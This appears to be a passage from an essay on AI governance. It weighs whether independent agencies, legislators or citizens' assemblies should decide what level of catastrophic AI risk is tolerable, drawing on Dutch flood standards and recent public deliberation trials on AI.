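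Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former White House science adviser, asked in a 2023 editorial in *Science* on whose terms AI would be safe. They argued, as Dobbe later did, that safety also depends on the people and institutions around a system. A body insulated from day-to-day politics could worsen the problem of who defines safety by locking in its founders' definition.

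The best reply is to give the agency a narrow task. Nearly everyone wants to prevent an engineered pandemic, so an agency that deals only with mass-casualty risks doesn't need a theory of fairness, and legislators can handle bias and jobs. But people who want to prevent a disaster may still disagree about what to give up to do so. The National Interest's *Technocracy and Political Cop-Outs* makes the same point about counterterrorism, where politicians talk of what is "necessary" although the real question is how much security Americans want and what they would give up for it.

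Some AI safety researchers object that insulating safety decisions from politics treats safety as a problem that experts can solve once. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which reliably do what their owners want but are still dangerous because of who controls them. On this view, safety is a permanent task for institutions that can check power, and better technical control of AI may help people who misuse it.

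Others reply that technical work and good institutions both help, just as the world needs both secure laboratories and rules that make scientists use them. They also think the next few decades may be decisive, because people could hand so much control to AI that later voters could correct little. If they are right, there is more reason to bind governments now. But even if AI safety is a permanent task, that doesn't rule out an independent agency, since central banks have permanent tasks too. The permanence is mainly a reason not to give any agency a mandate that nobody ever reviews.

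### Dividing the decision

Several of these objections are weaker if elected politicians decide how much risk is tolerable and experts decide only whether a model exceeds it. Blinder proposed a similar division for American taxes. Congress would decide what to tax, what to encourage and how much to redistribute, and an independent authority would write the details and publish its reasoning. He thought this could make politicians more accountable, because they now settle such questions without stating their answers.

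The Netherlands already divides decisions about floods in this way. Since 2017, Dutch law has aimed to ensure that nobody living behind a dike has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year. Engineers work out how strong each dike must be to meet that limit. A citizen who thinks the limit is too lax can challenge it in arguments with parliament without knowing soil mechanics.

An AI version would be harder to apply. Dutch engineers have long records of water levels, but nobody can say with confidence whether a model raises the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. If a law limited that risk, the experts' choice of estimation method would largely decide who passed, much as METR's choice of scoring rule could. Legislators could reduce the experts' discretion by setting limits on things that testers can observe, such as how often a model helps with a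 forbidden task, but they would have to revise those limits as tests improved.

Legislators may also prefer not to name a figure. Majone notes that agreement becomes harder once a law spells out its costs and benefits, and a politician who votes for any risk above zero gives opponents material for an attack ad. A ministerial override like Germany's might be easier to pass. An agency would apply a general standard, and a minister who disagreed would have to publish reasons and take responsibility for the release.

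*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) proposes a broader process for governments, in which officials first agree on procedures, people then debate what an AI system means for society, and finally somebody decides and is accountable for the result. Fourie wants governments to consider how a system could expand people's opportunities as well as what could go wrong. This helps in setting a tolerable level of risk, because nobody can sensibly say how much risk to accept without knowing what they would get in return.

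### Asking a sample of the public

A citizens' assembly could advise legislators on the tolerable level. Organizers choose members of the public at random, give them information and time to question experts, and ask them for recommendations. Pettit recommends a similar method, James Fishkin's deliberative poll, in which perhaps 300 people discuss an issue before pollsters record their views. A random sample of that size is accurate to within about 6 percentage points.

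Governments and companies have already tried such methods on AI.

| Trial | Participants | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, online | Rules for a chatbot's behaviour | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules and later added one principle to its main model's |
| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Principles for chatbots | Participants accepted humanlike chatbots if users were told |
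| Belgian government, 2024 | 60 randomly chosen residents | AI in the European Union | Recommendations to politicians |
| Taiwanese government, 2024 | About 450 people, online | Fraudulent advertisements, many using deepfakes | Parliament passed a law on advertising fraud that summer |

These trials show that ordinary people can discuss AI productively. In Anthropic's experiment, the public's rules overlapped with the company's own by roughly half, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in tests while performing about as well at language and mathematics. Taiwan's assembly came closest to influencing binding law, but ministers were already under pressure to stop the scams, so it may have influenced the law's content more than the decision to pass it.

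None of the four trials asked participants to set a tolerable risk of catastrophe. That would be harder than choosing rules for a chatbot, because participants would depend on experts who disagree about the probabilities. The sponsor also chooses the question, and Anthropic and Meta remained free to ignore the answers. The public did not choose the participants and cannot vote them out, so an assembly's advice works best when a legislature has to respond to it publicly.

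### What evidence could settle

| Premise | Kind of disagreement | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians will waive safety rules under pressure | Empirical | Records of waivers, delays and the reasons for them |
| Independent agencies keep such promises better | Empirical | Comparisons between countries and industries |
| Partisan conflict blocks safety laws | Empirical | Comparisons of states where AI is and isn't a party issue |
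| Experts can measure the risk well enough | Empirical | Forecasts checked against incidents and near misses |
| Preventing catastrophe should come before other goals | About values | Public argument and votes |
| People exposed to a risk should have a say even if experts would choose better | About democracy | Evidence can't settle it |
| Democracy should follow shared reasons rather than the majority's will | About democracy | Evidence can't settle it |

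Better evidence could still narrow the last two disagreements in practice. If independent agencies enforced safety rules no better than ministers do, Pettit would have little reason to prefer them. If agencies were much better at it, someone who believes in the people's will might accept one that parliament had created and could abolish.

Blinder defends the Federal Reserve in this way, comparing Congress to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would be tempted. Unlike Ulysses, who bound only himself, a legislature that makes its AI rules hard to change also binds voters who had no part in the decision. But the more easily those voters can change the rules, the less reason a developer has to fear the promised pause.
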